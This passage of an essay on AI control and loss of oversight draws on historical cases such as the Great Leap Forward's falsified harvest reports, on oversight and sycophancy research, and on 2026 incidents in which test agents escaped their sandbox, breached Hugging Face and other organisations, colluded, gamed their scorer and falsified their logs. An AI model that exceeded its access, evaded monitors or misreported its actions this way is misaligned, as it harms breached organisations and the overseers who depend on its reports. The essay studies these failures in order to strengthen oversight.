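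Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn show ten simulation runs of 100 periods each. In eight, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered, and nothing in the earlier periods indicated when this would happen. In the other two, control stayed high but collapsed when the simulation ran longer. The two researchers conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the superior no longer knows enough even to diagnose the problem. They acknowledge that a simplified model proves nothing by itself.

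The collapse depends on the assumption that the quality of an answer is proportional to the quality of the request raised to the power of 1.2. In an earlier version without the exponent, control varied but never collapsed. The modelers thought this unrealistic and added the exponent, citing Bartlett's work as evidence that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them.

The program printed with the paper shows why this small change matters so much. Quality runs from 0 to 100%. Each round multiplies a small shortfall by about 1.2, and the extra information then makes up 0.3 percentage points. A shortfall of 1 point grows to 1.2 and falls back to 0.9, so it gradually disappears. A shortfall of 2 points grows to 2.4 and falls back only to 2.1, so it keeps growing. The tipping point is about 1.5 points. A single message can lose up to 2, so one bad message is enough to start the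 decline, and one will eventually occur. How soon depends on the noise setting, which differs between the text and the program. About one message in 26 loses any quality with the text's setting, and about one in six with the program's.

If the extra information restored 2 points a round instead of 0.3, it would repair even the worst message at once, and control in this program would never collapse. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word, because the simulation describes organisations in which misunderstandings compound faster than anyone corrects them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn maintain that checks and other sources of information can only postpone the collapse, but in their own program enough correction prevents it. They mention, as one such source, the works councils that Unilever encouraged in the Netherlands, which gave management a second view of its own plants.

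The ten's situation would resemble the simulation more closely than most firms do. In the simulation, the superior learns what the subordinate is doing mainly from the subordinate. Rulers who had silenced courts and newspapers would likewise learn about their agents mainly from other agents. Control could also fail in one area while another looked normal. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give the example of the oil company BP in the 2000s, whose finances were in order while its management didn't know how dangerous its operations were. Accidents followed at a refinery in Texas and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

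### Overseers that are weaker than the agents

Calvo and Wellisz assume that a supervisor who looks closely at a subordinate's work can tell what the subordinate did. This may not hold if the agents are more capable than the supervisors the ten trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in games where one model, the Guard, tried to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They rated the models' play with Elo scores, the system used in chess, under which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences.

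| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Play the five villagers, who try to identify one hidden killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
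| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The success rate for Debate is much higher than the others but close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

Still, the effect of greater ability differed between the games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, which is what an overseer would want. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than auditors did, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. The working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect.

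The percentages assume the best possible use of what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. The arithmetic is similar to that of Williamson's model, although his describes a chain of command rather than a chain of trust between generations of models.

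Unlike Williamson's layers, extra steps can help here, because each one covers a smaller gap in ability. Suppose overseers in a game beat equally capable opponents ten times out of eleven, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides. An overseer would then beat an opponent 400 points stronger half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76% of the time and both would succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each would succeed 85% of the time but all four would succeed only 52% of the time, so two steps are best. In a game that favours neither side, a single step is best and succeeds only about 9% of the time.

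These results are early, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The models included GPT-4o, which newer systems have long overtaken. The researchers told the models to deceive, and deception that a model arrives at by itself may differ. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the escapes in Wargames were role-play. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps as independent, and they warn that dependence between steps in real oversight could make errors either worse or better. Later evidence from real work, such as Anthropic's review of its past bugs, reveals little about deliberate deception.

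Their framework also applies to a secure monopolist. If each new generation of AI has a probability *p* of escaping oversight for good, the chance of keeping control through *k* generations is (1 − p)ᵏ. With *p* at 10%, that chance falls below half after seven generations, which takes seven months if a new model arrives every month and 35 years if one arrives every five years. A ruler without competitors could choose the slower pace, but this only delays the loss of control unless the ruler uses the time to lower *p*.

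### How AI supervisors differ from human managers

AI might make hierarchies flatter. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) use a model to show that firms have fewer levels and wider spans of control when they replace managers with AI. This result depends on the assumption that the cost of AI capability rises no faster than the cost of human skill, and it describes the cheapest way to organise work, counting risk as a cost. They also describe a model by Xu and colleagues in which spans do not necessarily widen steadily as AI improves. Anthropic's monitoring is already very flat in one respect, since one automated system screens the actions of about 30,000 agents.

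Software also copies text exactly, so the ten could send the same written order to all million agents and it would arrive unchanged, unlike Bartlett's owl. The remaining loss comes from interpretation. An order to keep the ports open during a strike has to become thousands of decisions about particular ships and people, and every level that makes the order more specific interprets it in its own way. The ten could reduce this loss by writing more detailed orders, but they have little time and want agents that can act on their own. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole find the same trade-off in firms, where giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control.

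AI agents come close to the case in which Calvo and Wellisz found no limit to a firm's size. The ten could record everything and decide later what to read, so an agent could not tell which hours of its work would be checked. But unpredictable checks make people work because they want their pay. An AI agent has no wage to lose, and it may behave the same whether or not anyone checks. That would be ideal if its aims were right, but if they were wrong, the possibility of a check would not improve its behavior. An agent that cared about avoiding correction might respond to unpredictable checks, but it would already have an aim of its own.

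Copying supervisors creates a different problem, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each supervisor in the five-step chain has a 95% chance of passing an order on correctly and otherwise gets it wrong. If the supervisors err independently, close to 77% of agents will receive the right order almost every time, and the rest will stand out because they behave differently. If all the supervisors at one level err together, there is a 77% chance that all million agents receive the right order and a 23% chance that none do. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second an entire police force might misapply a law on the same day, with no officers applying it correctly to reveal the mistake.

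Errors might also be shared between levels. If one model fills every level and the first copy reads an order correctly, the others probably will too, so the chance of failure could fall from 23% towards 5%. The ten would have a more reliable chain of command, but when it did fail, the supervisors further down probably wouldn't question the order.

Shared faults do more damage when supervisors check work on its way back up, because a supervisor that runs on the same model as the level below mostly misses the same errors. Models with different blind spots would help, but a secure monopolist might struggle to get them, because it would have no competitors whose independently built systems it could use.

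Williamson's model is least useful when delegates have different goals from the ten, because it treats the missing share as waste and assumes that the share stays constant. When 77% of the work serves the ten, the work of about 230,000 of the million agents does not. If those agents make unrelated mistakes, the state is inefficient, but if they all serve the same other purpose, the ten face an opponent with a workforce almost a third the size of the one still serving them. Measured control loss could also stay close to zero for as long as such agents hid their purpose.

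Supervisors with the same aims as these agents would have no reason to report them, no matter how many levels of supervision there were. Copies of one model could all keep quiet without first agreeing to do so, as human colluders must.

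## What rulers are told: the Great Leap Forward and AI advisers

Williamson expected managers to garble reports even in a firm where everybody wanted the same thing. Officials who fear their ruler also have reasons to falsify reports. Chinese officials did so on a vast scale during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Communist Party leader Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. The campaign ended in the deadliest famine in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. For two years the government kept taking grain from provinces where people were starving, and researchers still disagree about how much Mao knew.

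### How the harvest of 1958 doubled on paper

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, trace the false figures to the way Mao treated his colleagues. At conferences in 1958 he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, as "rightist" conservatives for preferring slower growth, and both had to confess their mistakes. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while Mao promoted enthusiasts.

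Local officials then competed to report record yields, known as "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By 5 September the highest claim for rice, from Guangdong, was about 450 tonnes per hectare. Shandong province reported four times its real harvest for the year, and Sichuan reported twice its real harvest. Jilin, the most accurate of the 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures, overstated its harvest by 13%.

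Mao and his colleagues knew that officials exaggerated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this when he estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million, according to a later recalculation. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in a 1993 model of "yes men" that a supervisor who knows how subordinates shade their reports can correct for it and avoid being misled on average. China's leaders knew the reports were too high but badly underestimated by how much. Fan and colleagues suspect that Mao's own wishful thinking was why.

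The false totals then shaped policy. Until 1957 the state had based each area's grain quota on its normal yield, but from 1958 it used the harvest officials expected for the coming year. The leaders worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 to 116 million hectares in 1959. The harvest fell by 15% that year, yet the state collected at least 10% more grain than in 1958 and exported more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

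Few other sources of information could have corrected the error. The state had closed the private grain markets, so there were no rising prices to reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the record yields, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau relied on local offices that answered to provincial leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the provincial offices to report whatever would please those leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government later asked for them. Some accurate figures therefore existed at lower levels of government, but the leaders who needed them did not have them.

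In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false reports, and Mao purged him. Officials elsewhere learned from this and kept reporting high yields while hiding the deaths. A few reported grain shortages in 1959. The central government asked them to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they reported that they had solved it.

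Mao learned of the worst disaster on 24 October 1960. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people had died between October 1959 and April 1960. Mao sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961, and afterwards the government reversed most of its policies.

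### What the leaders knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what each level of government knew from what it did with grain. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to return to hungry villages, and the central government saw little of this. If both levels knew about a bad harvest, the province should have sent away less and returned more. The table gives their estimates for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–57 average.

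| Year | Grain the province sent away | Grain officials returned to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
| 1959 | 4 tonnes more (could be chance) | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | 4 tonnes less (could be chance) | 11 tonnes more |
| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

China's central government took less grain from provinces with poor harvests in the flood years of 1954 and 1956, but it did not do so in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already sending grain back to the villages. Fan and colleagues conclude that local officials knew about the famine up to two years before the central government did.

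This inference assumes that the centre would have acted if it had known. The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and demanded more grain anyway. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, draws on Chinese state archives and finds that the campaign's failure was soon evident and that officials purposefully ignored it. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the party's base, so letting millions of them die would have been political suicide, and that Mao did change course in the end. But their own account contains another possible explanation for why grain transfers didn't respond to the bad harvests. The 1958 reform fixed each province's deliveries based on 1957 levels, which would have made transfers unresponsive even if the centre had known.

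Meng and colleagues think such rigidity caused much of the famine's death toll. They calculate that the villages kept enough grain in 1959 for about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times their estimate of what people need to stay alive. The famine therefore depended on how unevenly the food was distributed. Mortality was higher in regions that grew more food per person, whereas in most famines one would expect the least productive places to suffer worst.

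Meng and colleagues argue that the state caused this by setting quotas in advance from past harvests and taking a larger share from fertile regions. In their worked example, region A normally grows 250 tonnes, region B grows 170, and each needs 100 to live on. The state expects an occasional bad year and sets quotas of 106 tonnes for A and 29 for B. When both harvests fall by 20%, A grows 200 and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107, so the more fertile region starves. They estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the deaths.

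The quotas may have been rigid because reports were unreliable. Local leaders sometimes overstated the harvest and sometimes understated it, and before the campaign they often hid part of it to keep for themselves. A fixed quota gave them less to gain from lying, but it also kept the state from reacting to an honest report of a bad harvest. The two studies can both be right, since exaggerated reports raise the expected harvest and fixed quotas then stop anyone from correcting the mistake. Even with better information, a ruler would have needed a policy that responded to it.

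### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the general problem the *dictator's dilemma*. A dictator wants to know who supports him, but people who fear him pretend to. The more power he has over them, the more reason they have to pretend, and the less he can learn from what they say. Farrell (2023) points out in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that this explains why authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. They want to know how angry people are without letting the angry find one another.

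Some writers expect AI to solve the problem by working out what people think from what they do online. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI would make it worse. Officials already manipulate any figure that affects their careers, and a regime without open criticism has few ways to notice when a system that learns from such figures goes wrong.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea with data from China. As Farrell describes the study, Yang took 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and scored them for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. Citizens who expect censorship avoid saying certain things, so a censorship system has few examples of them to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political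 crises. Adding more of the same data barely helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where Chinese censors could not delete them, improved accuracy significantly.

A regime that represses its own people can therefore get some information from freer countries, but a secure monopolist who ruled the whole world would have no such source. Censorship can also distort how a model represents ideas. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language models on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets of models associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom. AI advisers trained on censored text might repeat the regime's own opinions to its ruler as if they were facts.

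Still, autocrats can use AI effectively without knowing what people think. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* describes research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that police in regions of China with more unrest bought more facial-recognition systems, and that the use of AI suppressed dissent. Cameras can detect a protest that nobody predicted. Yang's result is also about speech, which people can withhold, so it applies less to facts such as the size of a harvest.

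### What an AI adviser could do better

An AI adviser would have helped Mao most by estimating harvests. Meng and colleagues distrusted the official production figures, so they estimated each province's output from its weather, land suitability, area and rural population. Those inputs explained 93% of the variation in production. An adviser with the same data could have told Mao in 1958 that Tan's guarantee was impossible, without asking any provincial officials. It would have been less reliable about the damage from the campaign itself, because the formula assumes that land and labour yield as much as they used to, and the Great Leap had moved millions of workers off the land.

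An AI adviser also has no post to lose and no family to protect, so the threat that silenced China's officials after Lushan would not work on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein writes that one advantage of AI for autocrats is that it helps with loyalty problems between them and their human agents. Developers can train a model to be honest, and Davidson expects rulers to have truthful AI assistants.

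But training can put pressure on a model much as fear did on officials. Developers reward a model for answers that people or automated judges approve of, and a ruler can decide what earns approval. Mao had to purge Peng and hope that others would take the warning, whereas a ruler could retrain an AI adviser and change every copy at once. The provincial statisticians kept their real figures in reserve, but a retrained model would have no comparable record unless the ruler had preserved the raw data and an older version of the model.

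### How much current models flatter

Researchers call this kind of flattery *sycophancy*. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define it as agreement when the situation calls for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages tailored to 953 invented users, with each message designed to get a model to endorse a questionable claim, and had another AI model grade the replies. The grader's judgements matched human ones about 92% of the time. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

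An ordinary user can avoid this by withholding personal details, but every adviser to a ruler would know who was asking and what that person had said publicly for years. Seven points is far less than the distortion of 1958. But the users in the test had no power over the models, and the test measured how often models went along with a claim, which is much milder than inventing harvest figures.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a larger effect with a simpler design. He asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 choices between two defensible options, such as two job offers or two names for a cat. When the user added "right?" to the preferred option, models agreed 7 points less on average than when the question was neutral, and within most model families the newer releases resisted "right?" more. But when the user first said "I've settled on" the option and then asked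 neutrally, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Even the models that most resisted "right?" went along with the settled decision, which suggests that they had learned to resist a particular phrasing.

Neither option in Parikh's test was wrong, so agreeing with the user wasn't a mistake. The test also forced a yes or no, which left out the reasons an adviser would normally give. There may be little point in disputing the name of a cat. The finding is still awkward for rulers, who often consult advisers after making up their minds.

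The cause of flattery in AI models is not entirely clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements that developers can use to train models. Raters chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the chosen reply was more agreeable in 28% of pairs, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. Parikh tested four open models at successive stages of training and found that later training raised agreement with a stated preference in all four. In one model, a single stage that trains on pairs of better and worse replies raised the effect from 19 to 42 points. Training might amplify a small human preference for agreeable replies, though neither study shows this.

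The choice of people who rate an AI's answers also matters. When a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Raters in a collection that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values preferred the less agreeable reply by 2 points. A ruler who let only loyal officials rate the answers would be choosing a narrow group of judges.

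The wording of the judges' instructions can also affect how often a model agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that scored its replies for qualities such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 3 points more often than one whose judge played down the same qualities. The effect was modest, the study tested only one model, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect. Nobody has measured what would happen if a government trained its AI advisers for years to respect the official line, and a government that did this would be unlikely to want to publish the result.

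A ruler who did want the truth would have good tools. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested six models and found that telling them not to flatter reduced sycophancy moderately but sometimes increased it. When a model was prompted to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell to near zero, and the model still responded to genuine evidence. The ten could also ask each question anonymously, or put it to one copy as a supporter of a policy and to another as an opponent. Mao could not consult an official who didn't know Mao was asking. He could send his bodyguards to their villages, but only a few of them, and only after he suspected something was wrong.

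It seems a patient ruler could largely solve the problem of flattery with these methods, but only by continuing to use an adviser that says a favourite policy is failing. Mao had such an adviser in Peng, and he had more than one reason to listen, because the famine also threatened Mao's standing in the party.

### False beliefs about the country and about the AI

A ruler can be wrong about the country or wrong about the AI systems that run it. Being wrong about the country leads to bad decisions that may kill millions of people, but the ruler can still reverse those decisions. When China's leaders accepted in 1961 that there was a famine, they cut the grain quotas and sent workers back to the villages. The state carried out these orders, as it had carried out Mao's disastrous ones. China went from net grain exports of 2.7 million tonnes in 1960 to net imports of 4.5 million the next year.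 Estimated excess deaths fell from 10.1 million to 2.1 million, although other changes also contributed.

Only a false belief about the AI systems themselves leads directly to loss of control, and the ten might have no such second chance to correct it. They would hand over the army or the power grid because they believed that the systems would obey a shutdown order, report their own faults and leave the monitoring records alone. By the time they found out they were wrong, the systems might be able to refuse correction.

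An AI system's loyalty is also harder to check than a harvest report. Weather and soil records can expose a false harvest report, but no comparable data show what a system would do if it had the chance to disobey. Asking the system is almost useless. Suppose the ten think there is a 10% chance that their system is misaligned. If an aligned system would always declare its loyalty and a misaligned one would do so 95% of the time, hearing the declaration should lower their estimate only to about 9.5%.

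Flattery could produce the same declaration without any plan to deceive. When users made disputed claims about the nature of AI itself, raters in two of the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined preferred the more agreeable reply, by 11 and 12 points. In the third, raters preferred the less agreeable reply by 3 points. A model that learned from the first two might confirm whatever its user believed about it. Such a model would tell rulers who were sure of its loyalty that they were right, whether or not it was loyal.

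The two kinds of error are connected. A monitor's report of a fault in the system running the police would be very unwelcome, because acting on it might mean taking the police offline. A group that had retrained its advisers whenever they criticised its policies would probably retrain that monitor too, and would then lose its warning about the systems as well. The ten can, however, use facts about the country to test the AI's honesty. They can weigh the grain in a few hundred stores themselves and compare the result with what the AI reported. A false report about the grain would be a reason to doubt its other reports, though accurate figures would not prove that it was honest about itself.

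### Mao stayed in power

Mao was wrong about the famine, or ignored it, for about two years, and he kept his position. The government blamed the weather and corrupt officials, and let peasants punish local leaders for crimes committed during the famine. Party members criticised Mao at a large meeting in 1962, after which Liu Shaoqi largely sidelined him. Four years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu. Mao's case is good evidence that a ruler can receive badly distorted reports for years without losing control to the people who write them.

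Other misinformed rulers have lost power. Farrell gives the examples of East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring, where hidden anger turned into sudden revolt. But those rulers lost power to their citizens, not to the officials who had misinformed them, and a ruler with an AI police force might survive such a revolt.

Chinese officials lied to please Mao because their careers depended on him. Some also deceived him about their own conduct, giving stored grain to starving villages and misreporting what was left in the granaries. But they were trying to keep people alive and avoid punishment, and had nothing to gain from removing him. AI advisers that flatter because training rewarded approval would be similar, and could misinform the ten for years while still carrying out orders. The Chinese case is much less reassuring about AI systems with aims of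 their own, because a system that wanted to escape correction would have a reason to report accurately on everything except itself.

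## Outsiders who notice failures: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

If an AI system gives false reports about itself, only someone who doesn't rely on those reports can catch it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its agents were behind it.

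### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents during a hacking test | Staff on call traced the alert to the test and let it continue |
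| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, and shut the server down | Responders knew, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp what the agents' messages meant |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it within days, and OpenAI did not |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public knew that AI agents had done it, but not whose they were |
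| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity led OpenAI to the connection | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals, detected the attack. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the attacker had used and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own computers. While following it up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the files the agents had saved. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and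 learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI would probably have traced those credentials to Hugging Face even without the public disclosure, so insiders alone might have uncovered the breach about a week after it ended. Hugging Face contained the intrusion much sooner, and its records quickly confirmed the link.

The insiders' main problem before 11 July was how they handled the data they had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Staff saw part of the pattern in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On the last occasion they repaired the server, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. They seem to have treated each episode as a fault in one system. OpenAI now says some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. As the target,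 Hugging Face had no reason to wonder whether the activity was just an odd side effect of a test.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They published their findings on the same day OpenAI published its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

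The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and Wijk and colleagues interpret the attack on Hugging Face as mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

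Two findings are directly relevant to the ten rulers. First, agents coordinated without instruction from the people running the test, and some risked failing their tasks to gather information for the others. Second, some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. These were easy to spot, but better falsification would defeat the random checks that human overseers might rely on.

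*The Loss of Control Playbook* would class the breach as a bounded loss at most, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. But OpenAI didn't find and shut down the last copy from the family of internal models until 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### How far outside investigators could see

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could examine. The warnings in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident fell outside those limits, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they note. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting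 outsiders in future and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they caught late, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

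Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that anyone can download and run. If a controlling group owned every capable model, the victims of its agents would have to use that group's systems to investigate.

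According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and for companies to be legally required to submit to an investigation if they would not agree to one.

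### Other breaches in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, the agents had internet access although their instructions said they had none. The agents usually mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, but one older model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one case an agent published malicious software on a public registry. The registry's automatic security removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 computers.

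OpenAI reviewed its own records and found a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made it public. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

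In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company now monitors models in training as they work. This had let it warn the New South Wales government of a newer hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the victim knew |
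|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 20 July | Within days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | The developer, in a review after the Hugging Face disclosures | 24 July | Anthropic contacted them on 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The developer, in a review after the Hugging Face breach | August | 10 September |
| New South Wales government | About the end of September | The developer, by live monitoring | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |

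The victim noticed first in only one of these cases, and most of the victims were unaware, so the cases do not show that outsiders are generally better at detecting AI misbehaviour. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

The Hugging Face case led to the searches that found the Medicare breach and the three Anthropic ones. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it spends more than $500,000 a day on AI models that search its old records. Anthropic needed only a day to find breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The evidence already existed, but nobody had looked for it until another company's failure became public.

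Outsiders also changed how quickly companies shared what they knew. Kwon apologised to the inquiry and said that OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The press may have had a similar effect on negotiations between AI companies and outside evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Days later Anthropic announced that it would not veto METR's findings. The article may not have been the cause, because a source told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in the talks.

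### Would a group that owned everything notice?

Suppose the ten owned Hugging Face, the health service and every newspaper. Their state's departments would still have security staff and logs, and one department might well detect an attack by agents from another. But it would need permission to publish its findings, whereas Hugging Face needed none when it published on 16 July. If the ten or their AI systems decided the matter was minor, no competitor would start searching its own records and no foreign minister would demand an explanation.

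Four cases from two companies are a small and biased sample. Faults that developers catch and fix themselves seldom become public, so insiders look worse at noticing failures than they are. The sample also omits breaches that nobody has noticed, and the long list of organisations that OpenAI had to notify suggests that there could be many.

A monopolist might also avoid some of these failures. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and a developer without competitors could have waited a month. But extra time wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's breaches unless someone had used it to check for mistakes, because the breaches began with a misunderstanding about internet access that neither the company nor its contractor noticed.

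Better monitoring is a stronger objection. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read its agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, although it is easier to design an alarm for an incident one has already studied. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule might have stopped the test on 27 June. A secure monopolist could adopt the same monitoring and rule without anyone outside forcing it to.

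The ten would still need people who apply the rule even when the activity is valuable. They could set up an inspectorate whose only job is to find faults in the AI systems. They would have good reason to want honest inspectors, since a disloyal AI system would threaten the ten. OpenAI already had an advisory group of safety leaders and a board committee on safety in July. But even the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the agents' messages meant, and a committee above them could hardly have known more. An inspectorate would therefore have to see the raw records itself.

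### What keeps inspectors independent

Inspectors need to be independent of both the AI systems and the ruler. The ten could make them independent of the AI systems by planning ahead and giving them separate computers, AI models built by a different team, and enough trained people to check those models' findings. The investigators at OpenAI lacked most of this, so they had to trust a model that had been part of the incident.

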